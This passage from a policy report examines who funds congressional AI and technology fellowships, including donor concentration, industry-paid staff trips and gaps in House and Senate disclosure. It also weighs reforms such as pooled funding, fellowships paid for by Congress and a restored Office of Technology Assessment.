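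Good Ventures is the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. The other two mostly pass on money from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity whose holders recommend where the money goes. The filings name the charity but not the account holder. About 59 per cent of the three-year total came through such organisations, so Moskovitz's share could be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of that money was his, to 98 per cent, if all of it was.

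These figures show that losing one donor could threaten the programme. A single donor's share of each year's spending can't be worked out from them, because a large grant may pay for several years' work.

Other programmes share some of the same money. Impala, another grants database, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes a 2026 cohort of 15 technologists in House and Senate offices. Because of the grants, Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS are not fully independent sources of advice. One difference is that Horizon takes no corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs.

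Since 2023, groups with other views have begun training congressional staff. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers aides six weeks of talks and discussion through a "market-oriented lens", and Hammond's think tank runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Both expose staff to a wider range of opinions, but they teach people who already work in government, so they do little to help technologists get jobs there.

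AI companies have also reached congressional staff without paying their salaries. In March 2026, Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* described trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, paid for by a group full of lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI. In June, a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that those companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

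### What could be done about it

Reporters learned of many of these trips from the public travel disclosures that Congress requires. The House requires no similar disclosure for fellows' pay, so the public cannot look up who funds a fellow in a House office. POGO recommended that the House require reports on fellows' pay and that both chambers publish them online. Its review covered forms filed up to April 2016, and the House manual's 2022 guidance on fellows still mentions no such requirement.

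The Senate would also have to enforce its own rule. About 27 per cent of the forms POGO examined left out who paid the fellow, and 24 per cent left out the amount. Of the IEEE-USA fellows who had worked in Senate offices, 76 per cent had no forms on file. A completed form can still omit the original source of the money. For example, one IEEE-USA fellow named AAAS as his payer. The form would be more useful if fellows had to name the programme's largest donors, including the people behind any donor-advised funds. But disclosure wouldn't widen the range of people who apply.

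Pooling money from many donors would make a programme less dependent on any one of them. Stanford HAI's *Independence and Influence* describes a similar policy, under which the institute seeks money from federal research grants, foundations, individuals and companies while keeping control of its own research. A fellowship could combine pooled funding with a selection panel that donors can't appoint. The mix of donors matters more than their number, however. If five AI companies each paid a fifth, no single company would be in charge, but all five might oppose the same bill. The Senate rule addresses this by covering money from a single industry as well as from a single company.

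Congress could also pay for the fellows itself. At Horizon's standard rate of $130,000 plus $20,000 in stipends, 50 fellows would cost $7.5 million a year before training and administration. Members could still choose whom to host, and no donor would have a say in who was eligible. Agencies already have a publicly funded model in the Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which had its first AI-only cohort under Biden (GSA, *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*).

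A larger option is to restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports for Congress over 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators. It cost $22 million a year when Congress abolished it in the 1990s, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The restored office's experts would serve many committees, whereas a fellow mostly helps one office. Congress has partly replaced the old office by expanding a technology team at its audit office from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls that team "better than nothing".

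Kosar thinks private fellowships do more good than harm, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on them for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot largely agrees that government needs this expertise permanently and in-house. Public funding can also be lost, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment and the dismissals of 2025 showed. Congress could reduce that risk by funding its own posts alongside the private programmes, whose donors would be publicly disclosed.
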